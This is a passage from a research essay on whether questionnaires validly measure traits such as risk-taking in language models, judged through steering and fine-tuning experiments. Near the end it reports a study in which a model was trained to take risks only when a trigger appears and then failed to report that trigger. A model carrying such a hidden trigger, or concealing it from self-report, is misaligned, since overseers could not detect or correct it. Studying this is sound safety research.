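| A by 1 | +0.6 | +4 |
| W by 1 | +0.9 | 0 |
| A and W by 0.5 each | +0.75 | +2 |

A researcher who looks only at the questionnaire would choose the vector for W, because it moves the score most. The mixed vector is more misleading, because W accounts for 60% of the rise in the score (0.45 of 0.75), but behaviour rises too, so the result looks like good evidence for risk-taking.

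Woodward and Hitchcock define an intervention relative to a particular effect, and the mixed vector shows why. The vector is fat-handed with respect to the score because W affects S. But W doesn't affect B, so side routes don't rule out using the same vector to study how risk-taking affects gambling. A researcher could correctly conclude that risk-taking makes the model gamble more and still not know whether risk-taking affects the ratings.

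Now suppose she has found a pure vector for A. It raises the score by 0.6 every time, so A causes S, and by Borsboom's definition the questionnaire is valid for risk-taking. She then gives the questionnaire to many models without steering them. Let A and W be independent across these models, with variances 0.01 and 1:

Var(S) = 0.6² × 0.01 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.0036 + 0.81 = 0.8136

Risk-taking explains 0.0036/0.8136, or about 0.4%, of the variance in scores. The score and the behaviour correlate at only 0.07. If one model outscores another by 1.7 points, as Model B did, the best linear prediction is that it will turn over 0.05 more cards. If risk-taking had produced the whole gap, the difference would be more than 11 cards.

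The problem is that models hardly differ in risk-taking (A). The effect is respectable, with a coefficient of 0.6, but the standard deviation of A is 0.1, so raising A by 1 moves a model ten standard deviations. The researcher has found out what would happen to the ratings if models differed in risk-taking far more than they do.

It also matters that A and W are independent. If they correlated at 0.5 instead, perhaps because the same training documents raise both, the score would correlate with the behaviour at about 0.55, mostly through W. Eronen argues that a correlation like this can't support measurement in the full sense, because the score stops tracking the attribute when the attribute varies for some other reason. If a developer raised a model's A by 0.1 by training it on gambling alone, its score would rise by only 0.06.

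### Staying still and moving

Researchers usually run steering experiments to try to make the score move. It is just as important that the score stays the same when the attribute does. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both for language models judging whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence.

Chen and colleagues define invariance as the probability that a judge's verdict on a claim stays the same after an edit that should make no difference, such as a change of register. They define sensitivity as the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that affects whether the claim goes too far, such as replacing "this basin" with "all basins" in a claim about where a method works. They compared seven judges at a similar level of invariance and found an invariance of 0.945 but a sensitivity of only 0.319, so the judges failed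 to react to about two thirds of the edits that mattered.

They also prove that the sensitivity and invariance scores do not constrain each other. For example, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is perfectly invariant, and an instrument that reacts to everything is perfectly sensitive. They therefore do not report sensitivity without invariance.

The language model is the measuring instrument in their study but the respondent to the risk questionnaire, so we can't carry over the numbers. Sensitivity and invariance still apply to the worked example. When A rises by 1, the score moves by 0.6, so the questionnaire is sensitive. When W rises by 1 and A stays the same, the score moves by 0.9, so it isn't invariant. Steering on risk-taking tests sensitivity, while the experiments that Sühr and colleagues recommend, with reordered or reworded answer options, test invariance.

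Chen and colleagues could ask human annotators to read each edited claim and decide whether the right verdict had changed. Steering researchers can't check a vector this way, because nobody can tell by reading its several thousand numbers whether adding it makes a model more reckless. They have to infer that from the vector's effects.

### Seven tests

The easiest test is whether the ratings move in the right direction. Adding v should raise the ratings of dangerous activities, and subtracting it should lower them. If this fails, either v doesn't change risk-taking or risk-taking doesn't affect the ratings. But the vector for W also passes this test, so passing it is only weak evidence of validity.

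The effect should also grow with the dose. In the worked example, raising A by 0.5, 1 and 2 raises the score by 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. Real ratings can't rise above 7, and large doses may damage the model's language, so we should expect this only over some range. That range should include doses as small as the natural differences in A. Raising A by its natural standard deviation of 0.1 raises the score by 0.06, which a researcher would probably miss in sampled answers but could see in the token probabilities.

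The researcher also needs to test random vectors of the same length, to check whether the effect depends on the vector's direction. Suppose a model scores 2 on a risk-taking scale from 1 to 7, and a large vector disrupts it so badly that it picks numbers at random. Its average score will rise to about 4, which looks like a big increase in risk-taking. If random vectors produce a similar rise, the increase may only reflect disruption.

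Random vectors are a rather weak control, however, because they barely overlap with any specific direction the model uses. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically around 0.016. A stronger control is a vector built the same way from an unrelated contrast, such as formal and informal letters. For fine-tuning, the equivalent is equally long training on examples in the same format that have nothing to do with risk.

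A fourth test is specificity. If the vector raises ratings on a sociability questionnaire as much as on the risk questionnaire, it probably affects how the model uses rating scales. Reverse-scored items and items about harmless activities help detect this.

But a specific intervention may still change other traits. If risk-taking makes a model impulsive, then a vector that directly increases only risk-taking will raise impulsiveness too, and Woodward's conditions allow this as long as the effect runs through risk-taking. To distinguish such an effect from a side effect of the vector, we need a theory of what risk-taking should influence, such as a nomological network.

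The fifth test is whether the same vector at the same dose also changes a second manifestation of the attribute. In the example, B separates the vector for A from the vector for W. Kocielnik and colleagues designed their study around this kind of comparison. The second task should share as little as possible with the questionnaire. If the model has to type how many cards it will turn over, a bias toward high numbers could affect both tasks. Asking how many cards it will leave face down would reverse the scale, so a reckless model should give a lower number.

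The mixed vector passes this test too, since it raises both S and B. The researcher may catch it by making several vectors from different materials and comparing how much each moves the two outcomes. Any pure vector for A moves the score by 0.15 points per card (0.6/4), while the mixed vector moves it by 0.375 (0.75/2). She doesn't know the true ratio in advance, but if the ratio varies a lot between vectors and the effects are roughly linear, risk-taking can't be the only thing the vectors change. Vectors made from similar texts may share the same flaw and so give similar ratios.

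Sixth, she should remove the wording cues. She can write new items that share no phrases with the texts used to build the vector, and replace the 1-to-7 scale with a choice between two described actions. Suppose this lowers the coefficient of W from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves that of A at 0.6. A pure vector for A will then change the score as much as before, while a pure vector for W will barely change it. The questionnaire will also compare models better, because the share of natural variance that comes from risk-taking rises from 0.4% to 26%.

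None of this shows how much of the natural variation in scores comes from the attribute, so the last test is whether h·v, recorded in unsteered models, predicts the ratings and the gambling. In the original example, a researcher would need almost 1,800 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation of 0.07 at the usual 5% significance level.

If the scores come from different personas of one model, she can use a more direct method, because the personas' activations share the same space. She can apply the formula from the section on Woodward to give every persona the same value along v, then measure how much the spread of scores shrinks. If it falls only from 0.8136 to 0.81, natural differences in risk-taking contributed almost nothing to the spread.

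The tests of direction and dose-response are the easiest to run but the least informative, because a wording vector passes both. The test of a second manifestation and the removal of wording cues are probably the most informative about whether risk-taking affects the ratings at all. To rank models, a researcher needs the test of natural variation.

### From one model to many

Even if a pure risk-taking vector reliably raises Model B's ratings, that doesn't show that Model B outscored Model A because it has more risk-taking. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom et al., 2003) explains why a causal claim about differences between individuals isn't a causal claim about any one of them.

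Borsboom and colleagues give the example of Einstein taking an intelligence test. The usual data come from many people tested once, so they can support only the claim that a less intelligent person, tested in Einstein's place, would have scored lower. They don't show that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent, which would be a claim about what goes on in him. To continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 on one item, Einstein tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. The researchers find working memory and insight in this process, but no step where general intelligence, a concept for describing how people differ, does anything.

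If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller person. Changing his height has the same effect as replacing him with somebody taller, so claims about changes within a person agree with claims about differences between people. For most psychological attributes, nobody has shown this. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations by Molenaar and others in which different people had different numbers of latent variables. A model with only one or two latent variables still fitted the differences between people excellently, although it was wrong about most individuals.

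They were warning against inferences from a population to an individual. A researcher who steers one model to validate a ranking of many models infers from an individual to a population, and the worked example shows that this fails too. By steering Model B, she can learn that the coefficient of A is 0.6 in that model, but not whether other models have the same coefficient or whether they differ in A enough to matter.

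Suppose one model scores 2.4 on the questionnaire and turns over 10.2 cards, while another scores 4.1 and turns over 10.4. She could steer the lower-scoring model until it also turns over 10.4 cards. If risk-taking explains the gap in their scores, the steered model should now score about 4.1. Under the equations above, she would only have to raise A by 0.05, which would raise the score from 2.40 to 2.43. The two models would then gamble identically but still differ by 1.67 points on the questionnaire, so something other than risk-taking must account for nearly all of the gap.

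Borsboom and colleagues sort constructs by how variation within individuals relates to differences between them. A construct is locally homogeneous if the same dimension describes both, as might be true of mood and arousal. It is locally heterogeneous if the structure within individuals differs from person to person. A perfectly stable trait is locally irrelevant, because it produces differences between people but never varies within anyone. They found it embarrassing that psychologists couldn't say which category intelligence or the personality traits belonged to.

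How well steering imitates natural variation in a model's risk-taking depends on whether risk-taking belongs to personas or to the weights. If it belongs to personas, it varies within one model, and steering may imitate the change from one persona to another quite well. If it is a disposition that comes with the weights, it is fixed within a given model, and steering creates a state that the model doesn't get into by itself. Fine-tuning is then the closer imitation, since it produces a second model with different weights. Researchers can investigate the question by steering many models and checking whether the effects match and whether steered models behave like naturally riskier ones. Psychologists can do something similar by following individuals over time, but they can't set a person's traits.

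### The same evidence in the unified view

For a follower of Messick, these experiments are one source of evidence among several. Steering mainly provides evidence about response processes, while the comparison with gambling mainly provides evidence about relations to other variables. Neither provides evidence about the questionnaire's content or the consequences of using it.

The value of the steering evidence then depends on how the score is used. Suppose one bank keeps the same model for years and repeats the questionnaire after every update to see whether the model has become more reckless. The bank is tracking changes in a single model, so it helps to know that a rise in risk-taking would raise the score. The bank still needs evidence of invariance, because in the worked example a rise of 0.6 could come from one more unit of A or from two thirds of a unit of W.

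Another bank uses the questionnaire to choose between models from 30 suppliers. Its ranking of the models could be useless even with a steering effect of 0.6, and the bank would learn more from seeing how the 30 unsteered models trade. If the questionnaire scores predicted the models' losses well, a follower of Messick might let the bank use the scores for now, even if steering on risk-taking had no effect on the ratings.

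## What activation steering experiments have found

A steering vector v is usually the difference between a model's average activations in two contrasting conditions, such as a risky and a cautious one. Steering replaces the residual stream h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. In a toy model with three activations, the averages might be (4, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 6). Then v = (3, 0, −4), and steering with α = 0.5 raises the first activation by 1.5, lowers the third by 2 and leaves the second unchanged.

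Researchers have steered language models in roughly this way since at least 2023. Much of the later work on character traits follows *Persona vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and others. They used some system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) to tell the model to show a trait, and others to tell it to show the opposite. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations over the two sets of answers. They used such vectors to both monitor and change traits.

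Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied this recipe to 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1 score the replies. As they raised the steering strength from 1 to 20, the trait became more obvious in the replies and then less so, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100, slightly above the 87.9 for a plain prompt. Across the 50 behaviours, the size of the contrast between the two conditions did not predict how well steering produced the trait (r = −0.045).

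GPT-4.1 judged only the text, though. Kocielnik and colleagues also measured choices, because a model that writes like a thrill-seeker may still turn over very few cards in a gambling task.

### Nine ways to make a risk vector

Kocielnik and colleagues compared nine methods, which differ mainly in where the contrast comes from:

- **Task instructions (two methods).** One contrasts "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" with an order to be extremely cautious. The other contrasts the intention to follow a "gain-seeking" strategy with the intention to follow a "loss-averse" one.
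- **The model's own choices (two methods).** These use no descriptions of risk. The researchers show the model many versions of a gambling task, rank them by how far it would go in each, and contrast its activations on the top half with those on the bottom half.
- **Descriptions of risk-takers (three methods).** One has a clause for each area of the Blais and Weber questionnaire, such as someone who bets a large sum on a single hand of cards. One describes thrill-seekers, and one follows the persona-vector recipe.
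- **Big Five profiles (two methods).** These describe someone open, outgoing, careless, disagreeable and calm, which is the profile that Nicholson and colleagues found in human risk-takers in 2005. They never mention risk.

They tested the vectors on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3. In the card task, the model learns how many of 32 face-down cards are loss cards and what it stands to gain or lose, then says how many it would turn over. In the balloon task, each pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is gone. The model says in advance how many times it would pump. In both tasks, the score is the log-odds that it goes beyond half the maximum:

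log P(k > k_max/2) − log P(k ≤ k_max/2)

where k is the number of cards or pumps.

The two questionnaires were Blais and Weber's risk questionnaire and a 44-item Big Five test. Kocielnik and colleagues scored the Big Five test by how closely the answers matched Nicholson's profile. None of its items mention risk, and 16 are reverse-scored, whereas the risk questionnaire has no reverse-scored items.

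For each steering vector, and for eight random vectors per model, the researchers measured the swing, which is the score at a dose of +1 minus the score at −1. A vector "cleared the control" if its swing was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random swing. They repeated each test in 20 conditions, varying the persona in the prompt, the layer and the way the vector was constructed, so the result doesn't depend on one phrase that happened to work.

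### Talking about risk and taking it

The vectors from descriptions, including the Big Five profiles, changed what the models said about themselves. Their effects exceeded the control in 31 of 40 questionnaire cells (a cell is one method in one model on one questionnaire) and in none of the 40 gambling-task cells. For descriptions of risk-takers, the median swing was 6.6 random-vector standard deviations on the questionnaires and 0.7 on the tasks. For Big Five profiles, it was 8.9 on the questionnaires and 0.4 on the tasks.

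The description vectors moved the partly reverse-scored Big Five test about as much as the risk questionnaire, so they seem to have changed the content of the self-description rather than just creating a preference for high numbers. Even at up to eight times the usual dose, the average effect on gambling stayed between 0 and 1.3 random-vector standard deviations, and at some doses Qwen became more cautious with cards.

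By contrast, the vectors from the models' own choices exceeded the control in all 16 behaviour cells, with a median swing of 42.1. Their median swing on the questionnaires was only 1.8, well within the range for random vectors.

Only the vectors from task instructions affected both behaviour and questionnaire answers, exceeding the control in 11 of 16 behaviour cells and 24 of 32 questionnaire cells. Although this seems to support causal realism, since one internal change raises both the ratings and the risks taken, an instruction to flip as many cards as possible contains the idea of a large number as well as an attitude to risk, and the card task is answered with a number.

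Kocielnik and colleagues made twelve "shortcut" vectors from contrasts in features such as task wording, quantities and answer format. They then subtracted from each steering vector the part that lay along these twelve. The instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on gambling (95% interval: 18 to 47%), and the remaining effect did not exceed the control's at any dose. Removing the quantity cues caused most of the loss. The vectors kept more of their effect on the questionnaires, about 65%.

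They argue that any shortcut they overlooked would make the remaining 32% too high, so the true effect on gambling may be even smaller. However, the 32% could also be too low. Taking a risk in the card task means choosing more cards, so a vector for quantity may overlap with a real willingness to take risks, and subtracting it would remove some of both. They acknowledge that the cues may be part of what the instruction was meant to convey. The result shows that most of the effect depended on something the vector shared with plain talk about quantities, but not that this shared part was unrelated to risk.

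Vectors that change a model's gambling also barely overlap with vectors that change its ratings of its own risk-taking. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the overlap from a vector, it kept 92 to 102% of its effect in the cases they tested. By combining a vector of each kind, they could usually push a model's reported and actual risk-taking in the same direction or in opposite directions.

### What do the own-choice vectors change?

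One could argue that the own-choice vectors are the real risk-taking vectors, since they change what the model does. If so, the questionnaires fail condition (b) badly, because the ratings hardly move when the attribute changes a great deal.

But these vectors mostly work only in the task they came from. In tests of one method, a vector from the card task changed the log-odds by 0.85 in that task and by 0.12 in the balloon task. The first change would raise a 40% chance of going past the halfway point to 61%, and the second to 43%. The corresponding vector from the balloon task changed the log-odds by 1.63 in that task and by 0.03 in the card task. Across both methods and all four models, own-choice vectors kept 7% of their effect on the other task, less than they should keep if they represented a general tolerance for danger.

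This may be because of how Kocielnik and colleagues made these vectors. They compared card games in which the model would turn over many cards with games in which it would turn over few, but those games also differ in how good a bet they are. Any sensible player, bold or timid, turns over more cards when one of the 32 is a loss card than when ten are. The vector could therefore represent something like "this game looks favourable". If so, adding it changes the model's estimate of the game's danger but not its tolerance of perceived danger, and there is no reason to expect the rating for sky-diving to change.

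A researcher could avoid this by giving the model the same card game under many personas, then contrasting the activations of personas that turn over many cards with those of personas that turn over few. The number of loss cards would then be the same for both groups.

### Asking a model how happy it is

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied ratings of four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Impulsivity is the closest of these to risk-taking. They also tracked how the states and the ratings vary naturally over ordinary conversations.

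The experiments used eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another language model that played the user. After every turn, the model was asked in a separate copy of the conversation to rate, for example, how happy it was "right now" from 0 to 9. The copy was then discarded so that the question could not influence later turns.

For each state, the researchers also made a probe, which is a direction in activation space. They found it by contrasting responses to the same questions under two system prompts, such as a sad one and a happy one. The probe score is the projection of the model's activations onto this direction. They measured this score over the response just before the rating question, and again where the model begins its answer to that question.

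Two checks that don't involve ratings suggest that the probes pick up something real. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along a probe, another language model correctly identified which of two replies sounded happier, or more impulsive, 63 to 97% of the time. When they told the models to respond "in the happiest way possible" and then removed the instruction, the probe score on the new response was higher than after the opposite instruction. The difference was in the expected direction for all 32 combinations of model and state, and it was statistically significant in 31.

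Steering also changed the ratings significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. The average change from negative to positive steering was 2.1 points for wellbeing and between 0.9 and 1.0 for the other three states. From these results alone, researchers might have concluded that a model's rating measures its state.

The results look very different for natural variation, without steering. Probe scores taken before the question explained about 1% of the variance in ratings within conversations. A model gave almost the same rating whether or not the probe scored its last response as happier than usual. Over ten turns, the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell on average, while the corresponding ratings rose.

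The probe explained 8.4% of the variance when applied to activations at the start of the answer. But the model computes the rating from those same activations, and Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probe may partly be detecting the rating itself.

They also found that the question shifted the probe score by about three standard deviations, compared with the same position before the model's next ordinary reply. They conclude that asking the question disturbs the model's state, but asking about the length of the last response shifted the score just as much. Perhaps any request for a single digit has this effect, since the model is about to write "5" instead of a friendly paragraph, and the probes were derived from paragraphs. In that case, the shift doesn't necessarily mean that asking about feelings changes them. Either way, the score at the start of the answer is a poor measure of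 the state during the conversation.

The ratings weren't specific to their own probes. A rating was more strongly related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations, and chance alone would give 8. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the happiness rating rose by 0.77 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the interest probe, but by only 0.10 for each standard deviation of the happiness probe. The probes were partly similar to each other, but this explained little of the pattern. A model's ratings of its own state were also related almost as strongly to its ratings of the user's state as to its ratings of "the assistant".

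This resembles the worked example in which steering reliably raised the score, but natural differences in the attribute explained less than 1% of the variation in the score. If the probe direction is wellbeing, the wellbeing ratings may be valid by Borsboom's definition in most of these models, but they are still nearly useless for telling when a model is doing well.

### What else steering changes

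A vector that raises risk ratings could also raise many other things. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects across 67 behaviours in three open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They steered each behaviour they could, at five strengths, and had an independent language model rate the replies from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

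Between 33 and 50% of the tested pairs were significantly linked, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. Their median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points. These effects were measured over the widest range of steering strengths that didn't ruin the text, so gentler steering should have smaller side effects.

Random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so a vector can easily beat them and still change thirty things at once.

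About 64% of the variation in these effects followed a single pattern, in which replies became either longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer. This is a problem for tests in which a judge reads the model's text. If a longer reply sounds more interested, a vector for wordiness would look like a vector for interest. Tasks with a one-number answer, such as the card task, are less vulnerable to this problem.

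The side effects also often ran in only one direction. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs. The cosine between two vectors can't predict these asymmetries because it is the same in either order, and it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. So a small cosine between a risk vector and a sociability vector doesn't show that steering on one trait won't change the other. Kocielnik and colleagues had better evidence for separating their two kinds of vector because they measured the effects of each on both outcomes.

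Some of these effects may come from the steered trait rather than a flaw in the vector, and Ong and colleagues' measurements cannot distinguish between these causes.

### Traits, situations and social tasks

*From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, July 2026) reports a possible counterexample to the finding that changes in descriptions never carried over to behaviour. Steering the Big Five traits in one 8-billion-parameter model changed both its choices and its performance on separate social tasks.

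Zhang and colleagues found steering directions with a sparse autoencoder instead of average differences. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into a few active "features" out of many thousands, each with its own direction. The researchers wrote pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation and looked for features that were active in one reaction but not the other. They then steered with these candidates and, for each trait, kept one that changed the model's open-ended answers in the right way.

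The feature for conscientiousness was active in 347 of 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of 500 careless ones. After the reactions were rewritten with different words and sentence structures, the counts were 349 and 20, which is some evidence that the feature does not just respond to particular wording.

The choices came from a benchmark in which a user describes a situation and the model recommends one of several actions. The model recommended the extraverted option 45% of the time without steering, 66% with positive steering and 40% with negative steering. Its recommendations shifted in the expected direction for all five traits, though barely for openness (54% with positive steering and 52% with negative, against a baseline of 52%). At least 94% of the answers were still usable.

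Steering with an ordinary average-difference vector, as a comparison, raised the neuroticism score from 21% to 93%, while the feature reached 44%. A researcher who looked only at these scores would have preferred the average-difference vector, even though only 14% of the answers it produced were usable.

On the social tasks, steering towards conscientiousness improved abilities including teamwork and managing responsibilities. Steering towards neuroticism made the model worse at following rules but improved its creative skill and social warmth. Zhang and colleagues consider the overall pattern consistent with findings in people. But some agreement would be easy to find when there are many abilities and both gains and losses can count as a match, and extra social warmth isn't an obvious consequence of neuroticism.

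These results have limited relevance to risk-taking. They suggest that a vector's effect on a trait can extend from one kind of situation to another if researchers select the vector by how it changes answers to situations. Kocielnik and colleagues instead made most of their description vectors by having the model read about a person. But none of the five traits is risk-taking, and recommending an action to a user, such as going to the party, isn't the same as taking it. Zhang and colleagues also didn't set out to check a questionnaire.

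### How the three studies compare

| Test | Kocielnik and colleagues | Martorell and Bianchi | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Description vectors raise self-report in 31 of 40 cells | Ratings move as expected in 25 of 32 combinations | Recommendations move as expected for all five traits |
| Controls | Eight random vectors per model; shortcut cues removed | Random vectors in two of the eight models | A persona prompt and an average-difference vector |
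| Specificity | No unrelated questionnaire for comparison | Weak: own probe strongest in 9 of 32 | Each trait changes a different mix of social abilities |
| Second manifestation | Description vectors move gambling in 0 of 40 cells | Steered text sounds different to a judge | Performance on social tasks changes |
| Natural variation | Used only to set the dose | Probe before the question explains about 1% | Features are more active in text that shows the trait |

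Kocielnik and colleagues used the best controls. Their second manifestation, gambling, is also the most demanding because it has little in common with describing oneself. Martorell and Bianchi ran the only real test of natural variation. Their second manifestation is less demanding because a cheerful tone and a high happiness rating are both ways of talking. Their random-vector control is also limited. In the two models where they ran it, only the strongest four of eight probe effects exceeded those of all 20 random vectors.

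All three studies pass the test of direction. As with the invented wording vector earlier, we can infer very little from this about the other rows.

### Is the questionnaire invalid, or did the vector miss?

One reading of the risk-taking results is that the questionnaire is invalid. The own-choice vectors changed the models' willingness to take risks but not their ratings, while the description vectors changed only how the models talk about themselves. On this reading, the questionnaire measures a kind of self-presentation that has no influence on gambling.

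On the other reading, none of the vectors changed risk-taking. The description vectors represent the idea of a reckless person, and the own-choice vectors represent facts about a particular game. If so, the experiments didn't test whether risk-taking affects the ratings.

For the own-choice vectors, the second reading is more convincing, mainly because of the 7% transfer. The description vectors are harder to judge. Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models the same descriptions as prompts, and these moved gambling in the intended direction for every method and model, though less than they moved the ratings. Even at the largest dose, the thrill-seeking vector had only a fraction of the prompt's effects, 21% on self-report and 7% on gambling. So the vector seems to lack something in the prompt that affects gambling. This could be the attribute, or the model could be treating the prompt as an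 instruction to gamble like a thrill-seeker.

Another possibility is that models have no general tendency to take risks for a vector to change. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that even in people, Frey and colleagues found in 2017 that gambling tasks correlate only weakly with each other and with questionnaires. If card-turning and balloon-pumping have separate causes in a model too, condition (a) fails for risk-taking in general, and a vector that "fails to move behaviour" has failed to change one of two unrelated habits.

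To separate these possibilities, a researcher would first need to identify a risk-taking vector without using questionnaires. The vector should make the model turn over more cards, pump more air and take other risks, such as running scripts it hasn't read. It should have little effect when there are no loss cards, because then there is no danger to tolerate. It also shouldn't change the model's estimate of how likely a loss is. If such a vector doesn't change the questionnaire ratings across a range of doses and in several models, the questionnaire is invalid for risk-taking in those models. If it raises the ratings of dangerous activities but not of harmless ones, the earlier vectors did not capture risk-taking. If many serious attempts produce only vectors that work in one task each, the best explanation is probably that there is no such general attribute, or that it isn't a direction one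 can add. Researchers could also use fine-tuning, since Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on risky choices describe themselves as risk-seeking.

On any of these readings, something can substantially raise these models' questionnaire scores without making them gamble more. A bank that sees a higher score after an update therefore can't infer that the model will take larger risks with cards, let alone with money. A follower of Messick would count this against using the score that way, even though it is unclear what the score measures.

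### Small models, few attributes

It is unclear how far these findings extend to the strongest current systems. Kocielnik and colleagues studied only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, because steering requires access to activations, which the companies behind frontier models don't give outsiders. Larger models' self-reports might match their behavior more closely. Martorell and Bianchi saw no sign of a closer link between the ratings and the earlier state as models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, but they tested only three or four sizes per family and ran all the models in a compressed 4-bit form.

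The studies also cover a narrow range of attributes, with one on risk-taking, one on four affective states and one on the Big Five. Kocielnik and colleagues also read each choice from a single hypothetical answer, and for the balloon task the numbers they compared made up only about 4% of the model's probable replies. An agent that manages an account for a month makes thousands of decisions, each in light of earlier gains and losses, and none of these studies tested steering over a comparable series of decisions.

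## What fine-tuning experiments have found

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects last, whereas the effects of steering end when the vector is removed. A researcher can therefore train a model once and then give it a questionnaire, a gambling task or a month of simulated trading without intervening on its activations.

The disadvantage of fine-tuning is that it can teach a model the answers as well as the attribute. If we train a model to answer 7 to items about sky-diving, it will get a high risk-taking score regardless of what it would do with a client's savings. A higher score after such training is no evidence that the questionnaire is valid.

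Most of the experiments below freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. In the simplest kind, a rank-1 adapter, a layer that used to compute Wx from its input x instead computes

h = Wx + α(a·x)b

Training sets the vectors a and b, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The adapter always adds a multiple of b, and the text affects only which multiple. If the multiple were the same for every text, b would be a steering vector, so fine-tuning can resemble steering.

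### From choices to self-descriptions

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on choices between a risky and a safe option. The training examples didn't label the risky option or describe the model. The researchers then asked, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) recounts that a model trained on risky choices answered "Risk-seeking".

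Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. They trained it, for example, to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. Then they asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, how training had changed its choices between lotteries, and where it stood on a scale from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). They classed all its answers as showing awareness of what it had learned. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer was enough to produce this result, and a much larger adapter across every layer did no better.

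Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked at what such training adds to the activations of Gemma 3 12B. They recorded the adapter's contribution at 20 tokens each of a training example and an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In almost all of the 780 pairs of contributions, the two lay along nearly the same line. They then trained a single steering vector on the choices, without an adapter. With this vector, the model described its attitude to risk at least as accurately as the fine-tuned model did.

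### What could connect the choices to the self-report

A self-report that changes after training without any self-descriptions is much better validity evidence than a score that rises after training on questionnaire answers, because the model can't just be repeating self-descriptions from its training. The model's choices also show, independently of the self-report, that the training made it take more risks.

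A causal realist also needs the self-report to have changed *because* risk-taking changed. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe how this can fail. Training might make a model riskier and separately make it more likely to call itself risky, which would violate Woodward's second condition. They quote Betley and colleagues, who had already raised the possibility of "a common cause (two different effects of the same training data)".

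Wang and colleagues' vectors suggest how a bypass could work. The researchers checked which words the vector for *safe* choices most directly favours in the model's output. Of the top ten, two were about caution, six meant something like "lower" or "reduce", and one was "clarinet". A vector that favours such words could make a model answer "safety" rather than "risk", and 10 rather than 60 on a scale up to 100, even if the model's tendency to choose safely played no part. Perhaps "lower" here means lowering risk, but the list doesn't show whether it does. One vector changes both choices and self-report, but that doesn't settle whether there is a bypass, because later layers could use the vector in two separate ways.

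Wang and colleagues also trained the model to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The trained model did this almost perfectly on new examples, but it was worse than the untrained model at reporting that it had a trigger. Betley and colleagues had obtained better results on the same reporting task. A model's self-reports may therefore not reveal recklessness that occurs only in rare circumstances.

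### Training on statements and on emotional prose

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on statements that reflect the presence or absence of a Big Five trait. These statements are much closer to questionnaire items than lottery choices are. The researchers used both supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to produce examples of the wanted text, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it to prefer those examples to unwanted ones.

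Researchers used two kinds of fine-tuning to try to make Llama 3.1 8B more or less extraverted, then tested the result in three ways. The first test was a multiple-choice personality inventory. In the second, the model said what it would do in situations such as spotting a colleague alone at a party, and GPT-4o graded its answers. In the third, a classifier trained on human essays estimated personality from the model's writing style. Both kinds of fine-tuning worked well on the inventory and less well on the other two tests. The researchers conclude that multiple-choice tests can overstate how much a model's behaviour has changed.

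The personality results are less tidy than this conclusion suggests. In an appendix on all five traits, Banayeeanzade and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning notably weak on the inventory for agreeableness and extraversion, which is hard to square with the main text. And when they trained models to express emotions such as anger or joy, the pattern was reversed. The table shows how often models expressed the intended emotion in free text, and how often they picked it from a list when asked how they felt, after 2,048 steps of supervised fine-tuning:

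| Model | Free text | Picking from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 80.3% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.0% | 46.2% |

Picking from a list isn't the difficulty, since all four models scored 100% when simply prompted to be angry or joyful. The difference probably comes from the training data. The emotion experiment trained on everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, which look like free text, not a list of options. In both experiments, training seems to have worked best on the test most like the training data. That makes the lottery results more interesting, because a choice between two bets doesn't look much like a self-description.

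### Planting an attribute and looking for it

Psychologists sometimes validate a test by comparing groups they already know to differ, a method called known-groups validation. For example, people in treatment for depression should score higher on a depression questionnaire than other people. The method's weakness is that the groups also differ in other ways, such as in their medication or in knowing that they have been diagnosed with depression.

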